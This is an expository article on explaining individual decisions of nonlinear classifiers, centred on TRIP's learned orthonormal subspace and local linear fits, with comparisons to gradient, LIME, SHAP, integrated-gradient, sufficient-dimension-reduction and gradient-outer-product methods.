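# Explaining a Nonlinear Classifier's Decisions by Local Contributions in a Learned Linear Subspace

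## What it means for a feature to contribute to a classifier's decision

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers describing an object and assigns the object to a class. For example, it might assign a loan application to "will repay" or "will default". The numbers are called features, and the object is called a sample. Feature attribution takes one sample and one of the classifier's outputs, and gives each feature a number for its share in that output.

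Such numbers are easy to get from a linear classifier but hard to get from a neural network. Some classifiers combine the two approaches by reducing the features to a few weighted sums and then applying a neural network to those sums. A linear fit to the network near one sample then yields a number for every original feature. The main example is TRIP (Tensor Reconstruction based Interpretable Prediction), which Maruhashi, Park and colleagues introduced in *Linear Tensor Projection Revealing Nonlinearity* (2020).

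### The linear case

A linear classifier computes a score

score = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is the value of feature j, wⱼ is its weight or coefficient, and b is a constant. With two classes, the sign of the score decides the class. Take an invented lender whose classifier has three features:

score = −1 + 0.04 · income − 0.10 · debt + 0.20 · years

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars, and the last feature is the number of years in the present job. An applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 15 and four years in the job scores −1 + 2.0 − 1.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, which falls on the "will repay" side.

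Each product wⱼxⱼ is a contribution, but it measures the feature from zero, and an income of zero is an odd point of comparison. It is usually more sensible to pick a reference value rⱼ for each feature and define

contribution of feature j = wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ)

The contributions then add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the score at the reference. The reference value rⱼ is usually the feature's average. Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and six years in the job, which gives a score of 0.8.

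| Feature | Coefficient | Applicant | Average | Contribution, from zero | Contribution, from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.04 | 50 | 40 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Debt | −0.10 | 15 | 10 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Years in job | 0.20 | 4 | 6 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Sum | | | | +1.3 | −0.5 |

Four years in the job count in the applicant's favour when the reference is zero and against the applicant when it is the average. Both contributions are correct, but they compare the applicant with different references, so a contribution means little without its reference.

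The table also shows why coefficient and contribution need separate names. A coefficient describes how the score would change if the feature went up by one unit. A contribution describes how far the feature's actual value has moved the score. Years in the job has the largest coefficient of the three and never the largest contribution. Coefficients also depend on units, as Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, illustrates with a formula that predicts a car's horsepower:

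2.466 · top speed − 13.13 · length + 0.063 · displacement − 206.9

Length has by far the largest coefficient, but only because it is measured in metres. If it were measured in centimetres, the coefficient would shrink to −0.13, but every prediction and contribution would stay the same.

Rousseeuw uses contributions measured from the average to explain individual cases in a data set of 1,000 German loan applications. In one case, a woman in her sixties applies for a small, short loan to buy a television, and the model predicts a chance of success above 90%. Every feature contributes positively to this prediction except the high interest rate.

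Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same distinction using a model of future capital, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The next dollar adds more to future capital if put into the second investment, which has the larger coefficient. But if someone has put 20,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 21,000 of the final capital and the second for 10,000. They call an answer based on coefficients "local" and one based on contributions "global". The rest of this account follows the more common usage, in which "local" means "for one sample", whichever of the two quantities one computes.

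### Scores and probabilities

Most classifiers turn the score into a probability. Logistic regression, the standard linear method for two classes, treats the score as the logarithm of the odds, or logit, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the class. Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 0 means a probability of one half, the applicant's 0.3 means 0.57, and the average applicant's 0.8 means 0.69. A network with several classes produces one raw score per class, also called a logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

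Contributions add up on the logit scale but generally not on the probability scale. Changing only the average applicant's income to 50 raises the score by 0.4 and the probability from 0.69 to 0.77, a gain of 8 percentage points. If we change debt and years first, the same 0.4 raises the probability from 0.47 to 0.57, a gain of 10 points. Income's contribution on the probability scale therefore depends on the order of the changes, even in this simple model.

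### Why a neural network has no single weight per feature

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Whether a unit is at zero depends on all the features together, so the effect of raising one feature depends on the input. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) points out that a linear model's coefficients are the partial derivatives of its score and are the same for every input. A network's partial derivatives differ from one input to the next.

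The use of those derivatives to explain a single decision owes much to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* by Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009). For two classes, they define the explanation of a sample x₀ as the gradient at x₀ of p(x), the probability that the classifier assigns to the positive class. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much. Some ways of explaining individual predictions already existed. Baehrens and colleagues name decision trees as the only kind of classifier that came with such explanations, and they describe 2008 work in which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko left out features and recorded how the prediction for one instance changed.

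Two experiments by Baehrens and colleagues show that a feature's effect can differ from one input to another, which a single weight would hide. In the first, a nearest-neighbour classifier uses four flower measurements to separate one species of iris, versicolor, from two others, setosa and virginica. The classifier outputs only labels, so they fitted a smooth probability estimate to the labels and took its gradient. The gradients showed that setosa flowers differ from versicolor in having smaller petals, and virginica flowers in having larger ones. Larger petals therefore make "not versicolor" less likely near the setosa flowers and more likely near the virginica flowers.

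The second experiment concerns 6,512 chemical compounds, some of which cause mutations in DNA. The features are counts of 142 molecular substructures, and the classifier is a Gaussian process, a nonlinear model that outputs probabilities directly. One substructure, the epoxide, raised the predicted probability of mutagenicity in almost all the non-steroid test compounds that contained it. In almost all the steroids that contained it, the gradient was slightly negative. Averaging over all compounds would have hidden this immunity of steroids, which toxicologists had discussed since 1983 but nobody had built into the model.

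Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can fail to show which features contribute to a decision. In the middle of a cluster, where the classifier is most certain, the probability can be at its peak, and the gradient is then zero for every feature. Where the probability is flat over a whole region, their method provides no meaningful explanation.

A local explanation describes how the classifier behaves around one sample rather than overall. Like the linear table above, it gives one number per feature, but these coefficients apply only to that sample. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, warn that a feature that matters across the whole data set may not matter near a particular sample, and vice versa.

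Some recent models build the local linear rule into the prediction itself, so nobody has to approximate it afterwards. In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026), a network outputs a set of linear weights for each sample, and these weights produce the logits. TICL³, a method for tabular data that Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum present in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026), fits a linear correction to the training samples most similar to the one being classified and adds it to a linear model shared by all samples. The mesomorphic paper defines a feature's local contribution as the weight itself, while Eisenberg and colleagues multiply the weight by the feature's difference from its training average. Their contributions and a baseline sum exactly to the class score, but the method then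 clips and rescales the scores to get probabilities, so the contributions do not sum to the probabilities. They also note that the contributions leave out how the features influenced which neighbours the method selected, and hence the coefficients, a limit that applies to many kinds of local fit.

### Four standard ways to attribute one decision

The gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of a class score or probability with respect to the features, evaluated at the sample. Each entry is the slope of the output along one feature, so it serves as that feature's coefficient.

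LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, creates altered copies of the sample, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the sample. The coefficients of this local model are the explanation.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the change in the output when a feature is added to those already known, averaged over all orders in which the features could be added. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to classifiers by defining the output for a partly known sample as the expected output given the known features.

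*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input, called the baseline, to the sample, then multiplies each entry of the average by the feature's value minus its baseline value. The resulting contributions add up to the output at the sample minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

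A one-feature network from Sundararajan and colleagues, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), shows why a baseline is needed. Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving the feature from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Along that path the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 attributes the full change of 1 to the feature.

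These methods nearly agree when the score is linear but diverge when it is nonlinear. For a linear score, the gradient returns the coefficients wⱼ. Integrated gradients returns wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ), where the reference rⱼ is the baseline. SHAP returns wⱼ(xⱼ − the average of xⱼ) if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee give b as the starting value to which the SHAP values are added, but by their own definition that value is the average score. The average score equals b only if the weighted averages of the features sum to zero, as they do when every feature has mean zero.

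### A network applied to a few weighted sums

TRIP and its relatives restrict where the nonlinearity can enter. Suppose there are d features and choose k directions in feature space, with k much smaller than d. Each direction is an axis. It consists of d numbers, one for each feature, and these are the loadings of the features on that axis. Written side by side as columns, the axes form a matrix C with d rows and k columns. The projection of a sample x is

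z = Cᵀx

which is a list of k coordinates. Each coordinate is a plain weighted sum of the features, with the loadings as weights. The axes are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and any two are at right angles, or in matrix form CᵀC = I. All the combinations of the axes make up the subspace. As Maruhashi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining hidden mechanisms*, derive in a later version of TRIP, orthonormality makes Cᵀx the best choice of coordinates in the least-squares sense: Cz is the point of the subspace closest to x.

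The classifier then has the form

f(x) = h(Cᵀx)

where h is a neural network. It can be as nonlinear as the data require, but only in k coordinates. With two axes, one can draw the samples and the boundary between the classes on a page. A local linear fit also becomes much smaller. In the artificial test that Maruhashi and colleagues built in 2020, two classes form interleaved spirals in a plane, and the plane lies hidden among 100 features. A straight-line fit in all the features has 101 numbers to estimate, from a training set of 220 samples of which few are near any given one. In the plane it has three. The price is that h receives nothing about a sample except its k coordinates.

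Explaining one decision takes four steps.

1. Project the sample: compute z = Cᵀx.
2. Classify it: apply h to z.
3. Fit a linear function of the coordinates to the network's outputs for samples near z, giving closer samples more weight. Its slopes g, one per axis, are the local coefficients.
4. Map the slopes back to the features: w = Cg.

Since gᵀz = gᵀCᵀx = (Cg)ᵀx, a linear function of the coordinates is also a linear function of the features, with weights w = Cg. Near this sample, w serves the same purpose as the fixed weights in a linear classifier, and wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ) is the contribution of feature j to the fitted linear function. The algebra does not show how well that function matches the network.

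Suppose the lender's three features are now measured in standard deviations from their averages, so that the reference is zero for each. The applicant is 1.5 above average in income and in debt, and exactly average in years. Let the first axis have loadings (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and the second (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The applicant's coordinates are then 2 and −0.5. If the fit near this applicant has slopes of 0.3 and −0.6, the mapped-back coefficients are 0.6 for income, 0 for debt and −0.3 for years, and the contributions are 0.9, 0 and 0. Years in the job contributes zero because the applicant is average in it, although it does affect the fitted score. Debt contributes zero because its effects through the two axes cancel at these slopes, although its loadings on both are sizeable. The slopes would differ for another applicant, and the same loadings could then give debt a large coefficient.

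## Learning a few axes and a nonlinear classifier together

In the lender example, the two axes were given, but in practice someone has to find the matrix C. TRIP learns the axes and the network together, because computing the axes first with a standard method and then training a network on the coordinates can fail badly when the boundary between the classes is strongly nonlinear.

### Axes chosen before the classifier

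Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the k orthonormal axes that keep as much of the data's variance as possible. If every feature has mean zero, this is the same as minimising the average of ‖x − CCᵀx‖², the squared distance between a sample and its reconstruction from k coordinates. The two goals coincide because, by Pythagoras,

‖x‖² = ‖Cᵀx‖² + ‖x − CCᵀx‖²

so whatever the coordinates do not keep ends up in the reconstruction error. The class labels play no part in this. If the classes differ along a direction in which the data vary little, PCA drops that direction. If several directions have equal variance and only some of them separate the classes, PCA chooses among them by accident.

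Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) does use the labels. For two classes with means m₁ and m₂ and a within-class covariance matrix Σ, its axis is

Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₂)

which is the direction along which the means lie furthest apart relative to the spread inside the classes. This is the best possible axis when both classes are normal clouds of the same shape. Maruhashi and colleagues object that many classes are not shaped like that, and that LDA can then fit noise. The factor Σ⁻¹ puts all directions on the same scale, so a direction with tiny variance counts as much as any other. With many features and few samples, some class means will differ by chance, and LDA has no way to discount those differences.

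### The TRIP objective

For inputs that are plain lists of features (TRIP also accepts matrices), Maruhashi and colleagues minimise

E = (1/N) Σₙ [ L(h(Cᵀxₙ), yₙ) + λ‖xₙ − CCᵀxₙ‖² ], subject to CᵀC = I

over the axes C and the weights of the network h. Here N is the number of training samples, yₙ is the label of sample n, and L is the prediction loss. For classification L is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

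The prediction loss pulls C towards axes on which a network can separate the classes, however curved the boundary. The second term, the reconstruction penalty, is the quantity PCA minimises, and it pulls C towards axes along which the data vary a lot. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the prediction loss. With λ = 0, the method is an ordinary neural network whose first layer is linear, narrow and orthonormal. As λ grows without limit, the axes become those of PCA.

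The penalty is meant to prevent overfitting. A matrix C with 100 rows and two columns has nearly 200 adjustable numbers, and with a couple of hundred samples it is easy to find some plane in which a flexible network can tell the training classes apart. Most such planes consist of noise. If noise directions have small variance, choosing them leaves most of each sample unreconstructed, which makes the penalty large.

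### Training with orthonormal axes

The constraint CᵀC = I makes training awkward, because an ordinary gradient step would leave axes that no longer have length one or meet at right angles. Maruhashi and colleagues get round this with a second matrix Z, which has the same size as C but no constraint. They compute its singular value decomposition

Z = PSQᵀ

where P has d rows and k orthonormal columns, Q is a k-by-k orthonormal matrix, and S is diagonal and holds the k singular values, which measure how far Z stretches its inputs. They then set

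C = PQᵀ

This keeps the directions in Z and discards the stretching. It always satisfies the constraint, since CᵀC = QPᵀPQᵀ = I, and it is the orthonormal matrix closest to Z.

One round of training on a batch of samples runs as follows.

1. Compute C from Z, project each sample to its coordinates zₙ = Cᵀxₙ, and run the network on them.
2. Use backpropagation, the standard way of computing derivatives in a network, to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and with respect to the coordinates. Call the latter δₙ.
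3. Average xₙ(δₙ − 2λzₙ)ᵀ over the batch. This is the gradient A of the objective with respect to C. The part with λ is so simple because, under the constraint, a smaller reconstruction error just means larger coordinates.
4. Convert A into a gradient with respect to Z, and update Z and the network's weights.

The conversion in step 4 is

∂E/∂Z = P[(PᵀAQ − QᵀAᵀP) ⊘ (S1 + 1S)]Qᵀ + (I − PPᵀ)AQS⁻¹Qᵀ

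where 1 is the k-by-k matrix of ones and ⊘ means division entry by entry, so the formula divides entry (i, j) of the bracket by the sum of the i-th and j-th singular values. Maruhashi and colleagues derive it by differentiating two equations that pin down C, namely ZCᵀ = CZᵀ and CᵀC = I. The first term turns the axes within the current subspace. The second tilts the subspace itself towards directions outside it.

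With a single axis, Z is a vector, C is Z divided by its length, and the gradient reduces to (A − C(CᵀA))/‖Z‖. For example, with two features and Z = (3, 4), C is (0.6, 0.8). If A = (1, 0), the objective rises with the first feature's loading, and the gradient for Z is (0.128, −0.096). This gradient is at right angles to C, so a small step rotates the axis without stretching it. A step of size 5 against the gradient gives Z = (2.36, 4.48) and a new axis of about (0.47, 0.88), with less weight on the first feature.

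The objective determines the subspace but not the individual axes. Rotating the axes within the subspace leaves E unchanged, provided that the network's first layer rotates with them. *Fusing Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point about a related method, which estimates a subspace and can use any basis for it. The rotation does not affect the mapped-back coefficients. If R is a rotation, the axes become CR and the local coefficients become Rᵀg, and CRRᵀg = Cg. Individual loadings do change with the rotation, so interpreting them requires choosing a rotation first.

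### The spiral test

Maruhashi and colleagues generated the spiral data themselves, so they knew which plane TRIP had to find. They drew a number t uniformly between 0 and 3.5π and placed a sample of one class at (t sin t, t cos t). Samples of the other class lie on the same curve rotated by half a turn. Each class has 100 samples on its spiral and ten more scattered at random over the plane, for 220 in all. After scaling both coordinates to a standard deviation of 1, they added 98 dimensions of normally distributed noise, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 97 with a standard deviation of 0.1. They then applied a random rotation to all 100 dimensions, so that every feature mixes spiral and noise. For the test set, they generated another 220 samples with the same rotation.

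Both standard methods fail on this design. PCA ranks directions by variance, so it cannot distinguish the two directions that carry the spirals from a third that also has variance 1. LDA depends on the difference between class means, which the spiral formulas put at a little under half a standard deviation. Chance differences in the noise dimensions add up to more than this. With 110 samples per class, the sample means typically differ by about 0.13 standard deviations in one pure noise dimension, and by about 1.3 across 98 of them combined.

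Maruhashi and colleagues gave TRIP two axes and tried seven values of λ, from 0.00001 to 10, with up to four hidden layers of ten ReLU units. They got the highest test accuracy with three hidden layers and λ = 0.01. λ matters because it scales the reconstruction error in the loss. The true plane leaves a variance of 1.97 unreconstructed (1 from the large noise dimension and 0.97 from the small ones), while a plane made of two small noise dimensions leaves 3.95. Choosing that noise plane over the true one therefore adds 1.98λ to the loss, whereas better prediction can lower the loss by at most about 0.69, the cross-entropy of a coin flip between two classes.

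| λ | Price of a pure-noise plane | Outcome in the spiral test |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 0.002 or less | Training classes well separated, very low test accuracy |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | Best test accuracy, spirals visible |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Spirals visible |
| Above 0.1 | 2 or more | Classes not clearly separated, plot resembles PCA |

When λ is large, the penalty outweighs prediction. In principle the penalty is the same for the spiral directions and the large noise direction. But in a sample of 220, chance can easily make a variance differ by 0.1 from its true value, and at λ = 10 that difference affects the objective more than perfect classification would. A network trained on LDA's axes behaved like TRIP with a small λ, and one trained on PCA's axes behaved like TRIP with a large λ.

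The test shows that joint learning can find a structure that both standard methods miss. But the conditions were favourable, because the signal has large variance and nearly all the noise has small variance, which is when a reconstruction penalty helps. Maruhashi and colleagues also knew that two axes were enough, and they chose λ and the number of layers by accuracy on the test set, so the best accuracy is somewhat inflated. They give the accuracies only in a plot.

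In 2026, Maruhashi and colleagues repeated the test with causal graphs as samples. Each graph has 100 causes and one effect, so it amounts to a list of 100 cause strengths. They renamed the penalty's weight β and used half as many samples, 110 for training and 110 for testing. The best value was again 0.01 with three hidden layers. The model overfitted at smaller values and underfitted at larger ones, and they again reported the accuracies only in a figure. The rerun supports the earlier result with less data, but its design also favours the penalty.

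### Nine public datasets

For a less tailored test, Maruhashi and colleagues used real data from nine two-class problems in the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets. The smallest dataset has 208 sonar echoes with 60 features, to be classified as mines or rocks. The largest has 11,500 recordings with 178 features, for detecting epileptic seizures. The highest number of features in any dataset is 590. The researchers scaled every feature to mean zero and standard deviation one, and compared TRIP with networks trained on the axes of PCA and LDA, using one to five axes.

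The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. TRIP scored higher than both alternatives on most of the datasets, and its advantage was largest with one or two axes. This makes sense, since with more axes PCA is more likely to include the useful directions by chance. The three datasets with the most samples needed networks with many hidden layers, which suggests that their boundaries are curved. The AUCs appear only in a figure, not a table, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

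The comparison has two weaknesses. Maruhashi and colleagues chose the settings by cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the data, testing on the remaining tenth, and rotating the roles, but the AUCs they reported also came from cross-validation, and they describe no further held-out data. Because TRIP had seven values of λ to choose from and the other methods had none, it had more chances to do well by luck, especially on the small datasets. The comparison also left out a network trained on all the features, so although the results show that TRIP's axes are better than PCA's or LDA's, they don't show how much accuracy a user loses by keeping only a few axes. A separate test on two three-class datasets, Iris and Wine, found hardly any difference between the methods in their best accuracy.

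### Sufficient dimension reduction

PCA and LDA are also weak rivals. Statisticians have worked since around 1990 on finding a few axes that suffice for predicting y by any rule, linear or not. They call the field sufficient dimension reduction, and its basic condition is

y ⊥ x | Cᵀx

meaning that once the coordinates Cᵀx are known, the rest of x provides no further information about y. Many subspaces satisfy this, including the whole feature space. *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* (2018) gives Cook's 1994 definition of the target: the central subspace is the intersection of all the subspaces that satisfy the condition, and under mild assumptions it is the smallest one that does.

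A weaker condition requires only that the coordinates determine the average of y given x. The corresponding subspace, called the central mean subspace, can be smaller. *Sufficient dimension reduction based on an ensemble of minimum average variance estimators* (2012) sorts some older methods by which of the two subspaces they estimate. For a two-class label coded as 0 and 1, the two subspaces are the same, because the average of y given x is the probability of class 1, which determines the whole distribution of y given x.

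An influential early method is sliced inverse regression, which Li proposed in 1991. It reverses the usual question and asks how the features depend on y. One divides the samples into slices with similar y, standardises the features to x̃, and takes the leading eigenvectors of

Cov(E[x̃ | y])

which is the covariance matrix of the slice means. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Here the leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the slice means spread out most. In classification the classes themselves serve as slices, as *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (2021) explains. But two classes have only two means, and two means give only one axis, which is the same as LDA's. Sliced inverse regression would thus fail on the spirals for the same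 reasons. It also requires that the average of x, given the coordinates, be a linear function of them, as it is when the features are normally distributed.

Minimum average variance estimation (MAVE), which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2002, is much closer to TRIP. It minimises

Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ [yᵢ − aⱼ − gⱼᵀCᵀ(xᵢ − xⱼ)]²

where the weight wᵢⱼ is large if samples i and j are close. MAVE thus fits a straight-line model around each sample j, with its own constant aⱼ and slopes gⱼ, but makes all the models share the same axes C. The product Cgⱼ is a vector of mapped-back coefficients. TRIP reaches such coefficients by fitting local lines to a trained network, whereas MAVE fits them directly to the labels and finds the axes in the process. Its weakness in classification is that it treats the label as an ordinary number. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification* (2018) points out this limit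 and notes that slice-based methods, by contrast, apply naturally to class labels.

In most of these methods, every axis involves every feature. *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* calls this a drawback because such axes are hard to interpret, and proposes a version that sets many loadings to zero. Maruhashi and colleagues argue instead that selecting a few variables can hide phenomena that arise from whole sets of weakly correlated variables, especially in biology. Each position seems right for some data, but TRIP's users have to read axes with hundreds of non-zero loadings.

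#### Neural networks that find the central mean subspace

The closest theoretical support for TRIP is Xu and Yu's *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2024). Their network's first layer is an orthonormal projection, as in TRIP, but they train the network to predict a number and use no reconstruction penalty. They assume that y = f₀(B₀ᵀx) + noise, where B₀ holds the true axes, and that the user knows how many axes there are. They prove that the first layer of the network with the smallest expected squared error spans exactly the central mean subspace, and that the span of a trained network's first layer converges to this subspace as the sample grows.

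The proof compares the errors reachable with the wrong and right subspaces. If the network's axes C span the wrong subspace, samples with the same coordinates can have different true values f₀(B₀ᵀx). Any function of the coordinates gives those samples the same output, so the error exceeds the noise variance by at least the average variance of f₀ among samples that share coordinates. If C spans the right subspace, a large enough network can bring the error arbitrarily close to the noise variance. Similarly, for a classifier with fixed axes, the lowest cross-entropy that any network can reach is the uncertainty about y that remains given Cᵀx, which is smallest when the subspace contains the central subspace.

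So with unlimited data, TRIP's penalty would be unnecessary and could do harm. Suppose the spirals lay in two directions with a standard deviation of 0.1, while two pure noise directions had a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 1, the penalty would be 1.98 higher for the spiral plane than for the noise plane, and perfect classification would improve the objective by only 0.69, so TRIP would select the noise plane. The penalty assumes that useful directions have large variance. That assumption may be worth making in small samples, but scaling the features differently changes which directions the penalty favors.

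In Xu and Yu's simulations, how well the network recovered the true subspace depended heavily on the amount of data and noise. They measured the distance between the estimated and true subspaces, where zero is perfect. For a discontinuous function of three axes in six features, with 1,000 samples, the network's average distance was 0.075, against 0.924 for MAVE and 1.652 for sliced inverse regression. With only 200 samples, the network's distance rose to 0.639. In a smoother problem with 200 samples and strong noise, the network scored 1.197, no better than MAVE, while a method that compares the spread of the features across slices scored 0.367. On weather records from Seoul, the narrow first layer lowered the average test error from 0.774 to 0.602, but it barely reduced the number of dimensions, since cross-validation chose an average of 19.6 axes for 21 features.

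### The average gradient outer product

All the methods so far build the axes into the fitting procedure or compute them from the labels. It is also possible to train any differentiable model on all the features first and read the axes off its gradients. If f(x) = h(Cᵀx), the chain rule gives

∇f(x) = C∇h(Cᵀx)

Every gradient is thus a combination of the axes. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a d-by-d matrix, the outer product, and averaging it over samples gives the average gradient outer product:

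M = E[∇f∇fᵀ] = C E[∇h∇hᵀ] Cᵀ

Unless h is flat along some axis, the eigenvectors of M with non-zero eigenvalues span exactly the subspace of C. Averaging the gradients would not work, because they can cancel. For example, if f(x) = x₁² and x₁ is distributed symmetrically around zero, the gradient 2x₁ averages to zero, but its square does not.

*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces the idea to work by Härdle and Stoker in 1989. Engineers arrived at the same matrix when they wanted to simplify expensive computer simulations. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, call the span of its leading eigenvectors the active subspace. They show that each eigenvalue equals

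E[(vᵀ∇f)²]

where v is the corresponding eigenvector of length one. This is the average squared slope of f along v. The eigenvalues thus rank the axes by how strongly the output responds to them, which the orthonormal matrix C does not do. Their example is f(x) = exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂). Its gradient is always a multiple of (0.7, 0.3), so M has one non-zero eigenvalue, and a single gradient anywhere reveals the axis.

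Most functions need more samples than that. Constantine and colleagues warn that the estimate can miss important directions if f varies only in a small part of the input space, and they give a step function in many dimensions as an extreme case. A confident classifier is close to a step function because its probabilities are nearly flat except near the boundary. M therefore mostly reflects the few samples near the boundary, and taking gradients of the logit instead of the probability can change the result.

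In *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct*, Trivedi and Wang (2020) handle more than two classes by replacing the gradient with the Jacobian J, a matrix with one column of derivatives per class, and averaging JJᵀ. They estimate the derivatives by moving each feature up and down by a small amount t and dividing the change in the predicted probabilities by 2t. This takes two predictions per feature and no formula for the derivatives. They prove that the resulting estimate of the average JJᵀ converges to the true matrix as the sample grows.

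The harder problem is that the true f is unknown, and estimating its gradients among many features is about as hard as learning f. *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) notes that the estimated subspace converges extremely slowly when there are far more features than relevant axes. It uses an adaptive procedure that repeats the estimate with shrinking neighbourhoods. Even with more data, the gradients of an average of y identify only the central mean subspace. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects* (2026) shows, in a setting with several kinds of input, that the span of M lies inside the central subspace but need not fill it.

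Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove a more encouraging result in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*. They fit a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between a new sample and the training samples, and compute M from the fitted model. The leading eigenvectors of M can recover the subspace from far fewer samples than accurate prediction requires. For example, suppose that f is a polynomial of degree 4 whose terms up to degree 2 already involve all the relevant axes. Accurate prediction takes on the order of d⁴ samples, while finding the axes takes only slightly more than d². For 100 features, ignoring constants, that is 100 million samples compared with slightly more than 10,000. After finding the axes, one can project the data onto them and train a second model in the small subspace.

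The theorem assumes a very large number of features, each taking the value −1 or 1 at random. Read literally, it guarantees little for a problem like the spirals. With 220 samples in 100 dimensions, the sample count is only slightly more than d, which is enough to learn the linear part of f. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so it can reveal only one axis. If TRIP finds the spirals with so few samples, it is probably because the reconstruction penalty almost rules out the 97 small noise dimensions from the start.

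#### The same matrix inside ordinary networks

An ordinary network has no narrow projection, but its first layer may learn one anyway. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, work that appeared in *Science* in 2024, proposed that in a trained network

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ (1/N) Σₙ ∇f(xₙ)∇f(xₙ)ᵀ

where W₁ is the weight matrix of the first layer. In other words, the first layer amplifies the directions to which the output responds most. They propose the same relation for the later layers. On four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation between the two sides exceeded 0.97 for the first layer, and in networks trained on 121 tabular datasets the median correlation was above 0.85. They have proofs only for special cases, such as a network trained on a single sample with first-layer weights that start at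 zero, and in the tabular experiments they also started those weights near zero.

One of their experiments shows that such axes can reveal what a network uses, even when that differs from what it was trained to detect. They trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs, and it reached 90.79% accuracy. The diagonal of M, which holds the average squared slope for each pixel, was large around the eyes. When they replaced the lips in all test photographs with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points, to just above chance, so M had correctly identified the region the network relied on.

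Radhakrishnan and colleagues turned the observation into a training method, the recursive feature machine. It starts with M = I, fits a kernel model in which the squared distance between two samples is (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′), recomputes M from the fitted model, and repeats. Directions with small eigenvalues shrink each round, so the method narrows its inputs gradually, whereas TRIP cuts them to k coordinates at once. Across the 121 datasets, its average accuracy was 85.37%, compared with 83.76% for the same kernel without the reweighting and 79.37% for neural networks.

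### Different axes in different regions

TRIP and a single matrix M both use the same axes for every sample. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) lets the axes differ between groups of samples. It fits a quick model to part of the data, takes the leading eigenvector v of that model's M, and splits the samples at the median of vᵀx. It repeats this within each half until the groups are small enough, typically at most 60,000 samples, and then trains a separate recursive feature machine, with its own M, on each group.

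An artificial function illustrates the benefit. It depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. A single recursive feature machine identifies all seven features as relevant. xRFM first splits on x₀ and then finds the right three features on each side. In data on New York taxi tips, the pickup location mattered much more in one group than in another. Raising the fare code and raising a transit tax moved the predicted tip in opposite directions in one group, but not in two others.

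Beaglehole and colleagues compared the method with others on 300 tabular datasets. It was the most accurate on the 100 regression tasks and third best on the 200 classification tasks. But M explains a single decision only coarsely, because it averages over a group that may contain tens of thousands of samples. The datasets on house prices and breast cancer were so small that xRFM never split them, so each got a single matrix. Beaglehole and colleagues leave open how well M explains predictions compared with Shapley values and other common methods.

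## Computing the contributions for one sample

Once training has fixed the axes C and the network h, explaining a decision requires only computing the local fit and mapping the result back to the features.

### The weighted fit

Let zₙ be the coordinates of the sample to explain, zₘ the coordinates of any training sample, and hₘ = h(zₘ) the network's output there. Maruhashi and colleagues choose the slopes g and a constant b that minimise

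Σₘ πₘ(hₘ − b − gᵀzₘ)², where πₘ = exp(−‖zₙ − zₘ‖²/σ²)

The parameter σ is the kernel width. A training sample's weight is 1 if it has the same coordinates as the explained sample, 0.37 at distance σ, and 0.02 at distance 2σ. Since the fit uses the network's outputs instead of the true labels, it describes the classifier, including its mistakes.

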